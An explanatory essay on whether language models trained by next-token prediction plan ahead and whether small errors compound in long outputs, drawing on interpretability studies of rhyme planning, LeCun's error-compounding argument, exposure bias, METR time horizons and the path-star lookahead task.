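Only the first term concerns the next token. The others arise because later positions use the keys and values computed from hᵢ. In a 64-token passage, what the model computes at position 10 can affect its losses at positions 10 to 64, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce all of them. If working out "Austin" early helps a prediction 20 tokens later, training can reinforce that early computation.

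Training can reward the model for storing information that helps it predict later tokens. But the tokens in the passage are fixed, so the model gets no credit for choosing a word that would have made the rest of the passage easier to predict. It can learn to predict the choices of human writers who were planning, but the loss doesn't measure what would have followed from the model's own choices.

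*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why information useful for later tokens appears at earlier positions. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it doesn't help now. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later too. For example, working out that the subject of a sentence is plural helps with both the next verb and a later pronoun.

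To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier computations. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help predict later tokens.

They first tried a made-up task that strongly favours preparation. The input was a series of random numbers. At most positions, the model had to output the current number, but at randomly chosen positions it had to apply a rapidly oscillating function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A two-layer transformer has trouble computing ten such values at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when needed.

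The normally trained models learned to prepare for later tokens. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that any one value had about a 90% chance of never being needed, the normal model's error score was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Teacher forcing can therefore teach a network to prepare for a later token when that is the only good way to lower the loss.

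Preparing information for later tokens helped much less with ordinary language. With the GPT-2 design, at 124 million parameters, the normal model had an average loss of 3.28, and the myopic model, which was not trained to prepare information for later use, had a loss of 3.40. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs (features computed for the current token that also help predict later ones) explain most of what a probe would find about future tokens.

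The gap grew when Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and it was no longer negligible in the largest models. They started from finished Pythia models and trained them further, which may exaggerate the gap because the myopic versions first had to unlearn habits from normal training. The passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment can show preparation within a few sentences but not a plan for an essay.

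### Changing the planned word

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about a later word by changing that information and seeing what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen did this for the choice between "a" and "an" in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that a separate network identifies. Each feature tends to respond to one concept.

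When the 14-billion-parameter model was about to write "an accountant", features for "accountant" were already active. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the planned word's features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

Only the largest of these models chose "an" reliably, in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Similar features appeared in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where a model is less likely to be treating the phrase as a single long word, as it might with "an accountant". The smaller models could do the subtraction in those sentences and still write "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the later word but didn't use it to choose the earlier one.

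Writing a rhyming couplet requires a longer plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, since a comparison with "like" suits a rabbit better than a habit.

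The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced a line about a meadow. Inserting the features at other tokens had no effect, so the model seems to select a rhyme at the line break and retrieve it from that token as it writes. This is the clearest case of a plan in all the senses above, because the information is present, shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, and lasts for the whole line.

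Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, object that the evidence for planning consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders can't check. They ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted the average hidden state for lines ending in one rhyme from the average for lines ending in another, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token as it wrote. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

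Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words before the rhyme led up to it. They took the second line of each couplet, removed its last word, and had the model complete it without seeing the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that models with at least 1 billion parameters plan implicitly.

That conclusion depends on a test that a model could pass without planning. A first line about night makes words like "dark" and "golden" more likely in the next line, and those words in turn make "light" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Steering also worked consistently at the last word of the first line, where it has much the same effect as changing the word. A model with no plan could write most of the second line and only then use the changed word to pick a rhyme.

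Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models do roughly this. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end activate. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened those features early in the second line, models above the smallest size rhymed more than two tokens early.

Their test for preparation was also stricter. They steered the models towards a new rhyme, and the larger ones produced it about 40% of the time, compared with up to 60% for ordinary rhyming. They then removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets, so the words it had written under steering hadn't made that rhyme easier to reach. The features they used captured only some of the rhyme information,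 so the test could have missed a weak effect.

A model's size alone doesn't determine whether it plans at the line break. Ma and Rui ran models on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied a single hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If the model then rhymed with "fear", it was using the information at that position. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, and five attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer) accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, copying that state had almost no effect, although probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models kept relying on the last word of the line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and Gemma's rate varied from 40% to 90% between them, but the contrast with the other models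 is large.

### How far ahead a chain of thought looks

Reasoning might require more planning than rhyming does. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on chains of thought from 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They treat the smaller model as an upper bound on planning because its reasoning was shorter and more decisive.

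For the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the true token more than half the time for the next two positions. The model was about to write the first of these tokens anyway, so the result shows foresight of one extra token, not a step of reasoning. The probe stayed accurate further ahead only on tasks whose chains follow a regular pattern, such as counting through a list of digits. It was much less accurate for Qwen3-32B on all the tasks.

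Predicting exact tokens is a harsh test of planning, because someone can know that the next paragraph of a proof will cover the negative case without knowing its eighth word. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to predict the final answer and the length of the chain.

One task was a version of parity, in which the model counted how often a given digit appeared. After the model had counted through the second-to-last digit, the probe on the smaller model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. The prompt contained every digit from the start, so the model could have found the answer earlier by looking one digit ahead.

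On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain of thought. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought, so they look more like an initial guess than the result of a plan. Chain length was predictable mainly where it depended on input length.

These results are evidence against a detailed plan for the whole argument. They don't rule out a loose plan, such as an intention to try proof by contradiction or Benzon's five-part story, because none of the probes tested for one.

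### Base models and further training

Much of this evidence comes from models that had further training beyond next-token prediction on ordinary text. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a deployed assistant, and both models Xu and colleagues studied had further training. Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used instruction-tuned models. Ma and Rui don't state which versions they used, but Qwen3-32B has no openly available base version, so at least that one had further training.

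There is less evidence on base models, but it does show some foresight. The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments used only next-token training. Maar and colleagues tested base versions of nearly all their models and found above-chance preparation for the rhyme in every base version, although the instruction-tuned versions rhymed better.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran the base versions of Qwen-3 on their grammar tasks. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters were better at choosing "an" than the instruction-tuned ones, but much worse at choosing "is" in the sentences that required subtraction, even though they could do the subtraction. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to look one word ahead in a common construction, and further training seems to extend the skill to less common ones.

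Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower their loss. Teacher forcing may also weaken the incentive to plan. It penalises a model for giving "an" too low a probability, but then supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant". When the researchers made the Qwen-3 models continue from the wrong article, the best of them still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant".

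A model that trains on its own output must continue from its earlier choices, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on it to plan. The smaller model in the study by Xu and colleagues did show more foresight than Qwen3-32B. But it had trained on the kinds of task the researchers tested, and its reasoning chains were about a tenth as long, so the difference may have little to do with planning.

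## Do small errors pile up until long outputs fail?

Even a model that plans will sometimes write a wrong token, and plain generation gives it no way to delete one. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that such mistakes doom long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an output of n tokens is correct is then:

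P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong (e = 0.01), a 100-token output is error-free about 37% of the time, a 200-token output about 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token output about 0.004% of the time. Cutting e to 0.001 raises the 1,000-token figure to about 37%, but a 10,000-token output is still almost never error-free.

LeCun made this argument in a 2023 debate and again in September 2025, when he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land. The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

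### Unequal and related errors

Some tokens are easier to get right than others, but this variation helps only if the average error rate falls as the output gets longer. Suppose that 100 tokens in a 1,000-token output each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the other 900 are always right. The average error rate is 1%, and the chance of an error-free output is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be slightly higher, at about 0.004%.

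Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does fall. They divide tokens into key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and ordinary tokens, which nearby words largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, then:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_ordinary)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a study by Fang and colleagues, only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. A model's loss on those tokens correlated closely with its performance on long-text tasks, while its loss on the other 91% was almost unrelated to that performance.

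What happens to long outputs depends on how k grows. Suppose a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and ignore errors on ordinary tokens. The chance of an error-free text is then about 40%. For a text ten times as long, it could be almost anything up to that:

| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in a 10,000-token text | Chance of no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
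| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| Not at all | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly than length and may stop growing, because even a book-length argument needs a limited number of critical decisions. This is plausible for an encyclopedia, whose entries barely depend on one another, but much less so for a proof or a computer program, where a longer text usually requires more decisions to all be right. The 9% figure doesn't show whether k levels off, because if that share stayed fixed, k would grow in proportion to length, which gives the worst row of the table. The researchers describe their model as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark.

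Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can make a bigger difference. Suppose a model misunderstands one request in ten and gets 10% of the tokens wrong in those responses, but makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error rate is again 1%, yet 90% of its outputs have no errors, however long they are. When errors cluster like this, the average error rate is a poor predictor of how many long outputs will fail.

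Clustering also makes a model less likely to get back on track after a mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that after a mistake on a key token, the following tokens tend to be consistent with the mistake. If a model wrongly writes that a contract expired in March, it may spend the next three paragraphs reasoning perfectly well about an expired contract. These extra errors don't lower the chance of a flawless output, because the output was already wrong after the first mistake.

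### What recovery changes

The assumption that matters most is that the model never recovers. Suppose an output is always either on track or off track. At each step, an output that is on track goes off with probability 0.01, and one that is off track returns with probability 0.2. If pₜ is the chance that the output is on track after t steps, then:

pₜ₊₁ = 0.99 × pₜ + 0.2 × (1 − pₜ)

In the long run, departures and returns balance, so 0.01 × p = 0.2 × (1 − p). This gives p = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. An output that starts on track settles near this level within about ten steps.

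| Steps | Chance of no error so far | Chance of being on track now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

A typical 1,000-step output goes off track nine or ten times, for five steps on average. LeCun's formula still correctly predicts that an output this long will almost never be error-free, but an error no longer means that the output will end off track.

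The purpose of the output determines which of these probabilities matters. If a model is working out an answer in a chain of thought that nobody will read, it only has to be on track at the end. A proof can contain an abandoned line of argument as long as a valid one replaces it. In a novel, however, a scene in which a dead character answers the phone is still an error even if every later chapter correctly treats her as dead.

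The recovery rate matters as much as the error rate. If the recovery rate were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the output would be on track only 9% of the time in the long run. Some mistakes are harder to recover from than others. A model tracking shuffled cups can apply every later swap correctly and still end with the wrong order, because correct steps from a wrong position lead to another wrong position. To recover, it has to detect the mistake and go back to it.

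Models sometimes correct their own errors. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the writer Gwern's observation that a model can write a wrong answer, then revise it and get the right one. The chance of a correct final answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes testing this by measuring how success changes with length and checking whether a formula that allows for error correction fits the results better than LeCun's, but reports no data. Miranda focuses mainly on systems that use a verifier to detect bad steps and try again.

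LeCun might not regard such systems as counterexamples. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that a pure language model doesn't search, and that systems which generate many candidates and use a separate network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". By this definition, adding a verifier could count as the major redesign he asks for. But a model that writes "that's wrong" and starts again is still generating text autoregressively, so errors aren't necessarily permanent even in a pure language model.

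His recent criticism also relies less on the formula. The Decoder reports that in a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, his main objection was that token prediction doesn't work for continuous data such as video. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he treated language models as essentially a dead end and called for systems that predict the consequences of actions. In October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he acknowledged that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, which he described as involving predictable sequences. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because one wrong token can ruin a program or a proof. His objections about the physical world could still be right, since they don't depend on errors compounding.

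### When a model's own text becomes unfamiliar

A stronger version of the worry is that each mistake makes the next more likely. A model trains on real text but has to continue its own text when it generates, a mismatch called exposure bias. Each mistake makes the text it is continuing less like the text it trained on, which raises the chance of another mistake.

Accumulating errors are a well-known problem in imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. Someone who learned to drive only from recordings of excellent drivers would see how to drive in the middle of the lane but never how to get back from the verge. A small steering error could put them in a position that none of the recordings covered.

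Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is equivalent to this kind of copying, which lets them apply a bound from Ross and Bagnell's work on imitation learning. If a learner's average error per step is ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total error over T steps on its own satisfies:

T × ε ≤ total error ≤ T² × ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes don't lead to more mistakes. The upper limit is the worst case, in which one mistake ruins every step after it. The first mistake could happen at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and it could spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner makes between 0.1 and 10 errors on average.

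The number of errors in practice can be below the upper limit if the model recovers quickly. A learner that always gets back on track after five steps makes about 5 × T × ε errors, a number that grows only in proportion to length. This makes recovery speed worth measuring.

Arora and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained without reinforcement learning. They gave it 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, and had it extend each one to a total of up to 512 tokens. They measured the error at each step by comparing the model's probabilities with those of another copy of GPT-2 that had been trained further on Wikipedia. They report that the accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

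When a small model from 2019 continued its own text for less than a page, its errors did compound, but far less than in the quadratic worst case. When it sampled from its probabilities, it accumulated about 39% more error than it would have without compounding. When it always chose the most probable token, it accumulated 61% more. In the worst case, the error over 512 steps would be about 500 times what it would be without compounding.

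The model typically failed by repeating itself. On a measure of repeated four-token phrases, its text scored 0.90 when it always chose the most probable token and 0.19 when it sampled. The average loss on real text can't reveal this problem because teacher forcing bases each prediction on the real preceding text, not on the model's own output.

Some drift is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose a model assigns its own text a log-probability that averages 0.01 per token higher than the text has under the distribution of human writing. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference adds up to 10, so a typical text from the model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable under the model than under the human distribution. With enough text, even a tiny difference makes a model's writing statistically distinguishable from a person's.

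But distinguishable text can still be coherent. A model that uses "however" slightly too often will drift away from human writing in this sense, but it need not contradict itself. Coherence depends on whether the model can still produce a sensible next sentence after text that no person would have written.

Whether small errors pile up probably depends on how often the model's training text shows people recovering from mistakes. Writers on the web often make spelling and grammar mistakes and carry on, so a model can learn to carry on after them too. People also often correct themselves in forum posts. But published proofs usually omit the dead ends, so if this is right, a base model should recover worst in the kind of text where reasoning matters most.

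A 2023 chess game shows how a long text can become inconsistent with its earlier parts. GPT-4 played Black against a chess program. The prompt for each move contained the whole game so far and instructions to analyse the position, suggest three legal moves and check the chosen one. GPT-4 played 24 legal moves. White then captured a rook and gave check, and GPT-4 suggested recapturing with its king, its queen or its other rook. All three moves were illegal, and it no longer had another rook. It chose the rook move and argued that it was legal. The explanation was as fluent as the earlier ones, so a reader could not have detected the error from its style. This was only one game, and GPT-4 had had training beyond next-token prediction.

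### A proposed limit on reasoning along a single path

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tries to prove that long reasoning must become unreliable even when there is only one path to follow. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability its current state gives to the right conclusion minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the ability to tell right lines of reasoning from wrong ones, the advantage after L steps is at most:

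ρ(L) = ρ₀ × ηᴸ

Here ρ₀ is the initial advantage. Suppose it is 0.9, meaning a 95% probability for the right conclusion and 5% for the wrong one, and each step preserves 99% of the advantage. After about 219 steps, the advantage falls to 0.1, or 55% against 45%. Liao argues that to go further, a system has to divide its reasoning into shorter segments and consolidate its results between them.

The theorem follows easily from the assumption that every step loses a fixed share of the advantage. Liao acknowledges that the paper assumes this and doesn't derive it. There is good reason to doubt the assumption for a language model, because written tokens stay unchanged. If one chain of thought contains "x is even" and another contains "x is odd", that difference is still there 5,000 tokens later, and the model can still attend to the earlier line. The assumption is more reasonable when the text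 is longer than the model can read at once, or when the model fails to attend to the line it needs.

One of Liao's experiments uses an artificial task that requires an exact sequence of actions, with no feedback until the end. With four possible actions and ten steps, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average. If a landmark confirms when the first half is right, each half takes only about 1,000 attempts. This clearly shows why intermediate checks help, but because the baseline guesses at random, the result doesn't measure how quickly a language model goes wrong.

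Liao also reports sudden drops in performance in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, and considers them consistent with the theory. Several other mechanisms could produce the same drops, including a constant error rate and errors that make further errors more likely. Telling these apart requires an experiment that controls which of the model's earlier outputs are in its context.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

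In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long a model can keep carrying out simple steps when it doesn't have to plan or remember any facts.

Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "river" is −42, the total should be 17 after "apple" and −25 after "river". The words specify each step and its order, so any failure is a failure to carry out the plan.

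The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, except for the smallest versions, which have 4 billion parameters. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer immediately. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although they barely differed on the first turn.

Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's formula to explain why a small difference in accuracy can matter so much. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is:

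H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. The formula LeCun uses to predict failure therefore also implies that small improvements in accuracy will greatly extend the length of achievable tasks, provided that accuracy keeps getting closer to 100%.

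However, the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. The researchers gave a model credit for changing its total by the right amount even if the total was already wrong, so the drop wasn't caused by errors carried forward in the total. The growing length of the text alone might have confused the models, or they might have been reacting to their own mistakes.

Researchers rewrote models' earlier answers, varying the share that was wrong, and then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, many models were less accurate than on the first turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, largely avoided this drop. But all the models that answered immediately did worse as the share of errors in their history increased, and being larger didn't prevent this.

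Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and note that people, by contrast, usually get better at a task with practice. They suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. After 30 wrong sums in a document, the most likely continuation may well be another wrong sum. A better predictor should pick up that pattern more reliably, so improving next-token prediction could make this problem worse.

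The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which reinforcement learning had taught to write a chain of thought before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes and more likely to get the answer right. That would fit a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to use reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias.

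The thinking models may have done better simply because they treated each turn as a fresh problem. Their earlier chains of thought were removed from the conversation, and their new ones didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models that answered immediately, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. However, prompting ordinary models to write out their steps or check their answers didn't remove the effect.

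In a final test, the researchers measured the longest list of numbers each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add more than six. Among the thinking models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5 had never corrected a mistake, its result would imply an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

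That is an impressive figure for a 2025 model, but adding numbers is an unusually easy long task because the order doesn't matter, so a model can add them in groups and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They did find self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including one involving online shopping.

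These results don't isolate the effect of next-token training. The models that answered immediately were not base models, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 had also been through some reinforcement learning, though not the kind that teaches a model to think at length before answering. All four leading models in the single-turn test had been through reinforcement learning.

### How long a task can models complete?

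METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how models do on longer and more varied work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes or the number of tokens it writes. METR has skilled people attempt most of the tasks, records how long they take when they succeed, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time.

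The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR wants each task to be a connected piece of work, so it doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. A more typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. This makes the time horizon a better indicator of extended coherent work than performance on a long list of additions.

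METR's time horizons have grown fast. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR's David Rein explains on the AXRP podcast (*47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time was seven months when METR introduced the measure in 2025.

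If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew more than 17-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This growth is consistent with LeCun's formula if the error rate per hour of human work fell by the same factor. So growing horizons refute the claim that autoregressive models can't do long tasks, but they aren't enough to show that errors don't compound.

If GPT-5 failed only through random slips that occurred at a constant rate, the horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR reported would imply a success rate between 40% and 63% on any task that takes a person 90 minutes to 3 hours. In METR's usual six attempts, GPT-5 would then succeed every time on at most 7% of such tasks and fail every time on at most 5%.

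METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Whether it failed depended mostly on the task, and much less on luck. We'd expect this pattern if longer tasks are more likely to include something the model can't do at all, but not if every hour of work carries the same risk of an accidental slip. Trying again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

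A more direct test would compare the horizon at several success rates. If slips occur at a constant rate, the length completed 80% of the time should be about a third of the length completed half the time. But METR (2026) cautions that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because it estimates both from the same simple curve, so its published figures can't show whether the rate is constant.

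The measure has other problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay, objected that the older set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models of the time, mostly in areas that AI companies specifically train for. METR said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added longer tasks.

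Models depend heavily on writing to reach these horizons. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between minutes and days is very large. Models do far better when they write more before answering, at least when they use the extra tokens for useful work. They should do worse if each extra token mainly added another chance of failure.

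As in the addition test, reinforcement learning contributed to these results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm.

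Models also do worse when the goal is less clear. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score is a very short output, so accumulated small errors are probably not the main reason for that failure.

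## What does next-token training fail to teach?

The argument about compounding errors assumes that a model has learned good next-token probabilities but occasionally makes mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small puzzle on which next-token training fails to teach those probabilities. When tested on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on, the models did no better than random guessing on the first step, then carried out the rest almost perfectly.

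The puzzle is a lookahead task. To choose an early token correctly, the writer must first work out a later one, as when turning 4 into 50 with three functions.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node in the centre and several arms leading away from it. The goal is the node at the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the start to the goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and there are two arms:

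7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the connections in random order, each with the node nearer the start first, and then gives the start and the goal:

9 4, 7 5, 1 8, 3 9, 7 3, 5 1; start 7, goal 4

The correct output is 7 3 9 4, which is easiest to find by reading backwards from the goal. The only connection that ends in 4 begins with 9, the only one that ends in 9 begins with 3, and the only one that ends in 3 begins at the start, so the first step is 3. Working forwards is harder because both arms look equally good until you reach their ends.

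Under teacher forcing, the model sees the true path so far each time it predicts a node:

| Node to predict | Path shown so far | Connections leading on from there | Loss once the model can copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 7 5 and 7 3 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 7 3 | 3 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 3 9 | 9 4 | 0 |

The model can predict 9 without knowing the goal, by finding 3 in the list and copying the number after it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to involuntary cues from his trainer. Copying is simple, so the model learns it early, and the later nodes then have almost no loss left to learn from. Predicting 9 could have taught the model to read backwards, because 9 is one backward lookup from the goal, but the model copies forwards from 3 instead.

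That leaves the first node, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the indecipherable token. To predict it, the model has to chain several backward lookups in a single pass. Training doesn't reward a partly correct chain, just as it doesn't when a model learns parity from final answers alone. Suppose an arm needs five lookups, and at each one the model could use any of ten rules, such as taking the number before the match or the number two places before it. Then only one of the 100,000 combinations works.

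This argument is informal, and Bachmann and Nagarajan point out a gap in it. Every lookup uses the same rule, so a model that tends to repeat itself would have only ten options to try.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples for each shape of graph, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. They trained two models from scratch, a small transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent network called Mamba. They also trained GPT-2 large, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They continued training until the models fitted the examples perfectly, which took up to 500 passes through the data.

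On new graphs, the models found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. Their accuracy was 48% to 50% with two arms, 19% to 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten. They had presumably memorised the first nodes of the training graphs. With 20 arms, the models struggled to fit even the training data, so those results are weaker evidence about this failure.

When the researchers supplied the first node of a randomly chosen arm, the models followed that arm to its end at least 96% of the time on all but the 20-arm graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. Small errors didn't accumulate much. GPT-Mini stayed accurate on paths of length 40 when given the correct first node.

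To test whether the copying shortcut was getting in the way of learning the first node, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to predict only that node, but it still guessed. The first node is too hard to learn alone, and once the model can copy the later nodes, training on them no longer helps it learn the first.

Two changes to the training did help. One was to reverse the target, so that the model wrote the path from the goal back to the start. The other, called teacherless training, replaced the revealed path with meaningless dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone. These are the results for GPT-2 large:

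| Graph | Ordinary target | Reversed target | Path hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 arms, path length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, path length 5 | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, path length 5 | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, path length 5 | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 2 arms, path length 20 | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |

Training on reversed answers is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, on the same graphs. So the objective can teach a model to solve these graphs if the answer comes in a convenient order, but not if it comes in the usual order.

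When the path is hidden, learning to predict the 9 again teaches the model to read backwards from the goal. As we'd expect, the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first. But hiding the path makes training much harder. GPT-2 large couldn't fit the data for the longest paths, GPT-Mini solved only the simplest graphs, and Mamba solved none. Hiding the path also gives up ordinary generation, because the model predicts the path from dummy tokens instead of from its own earlier output.

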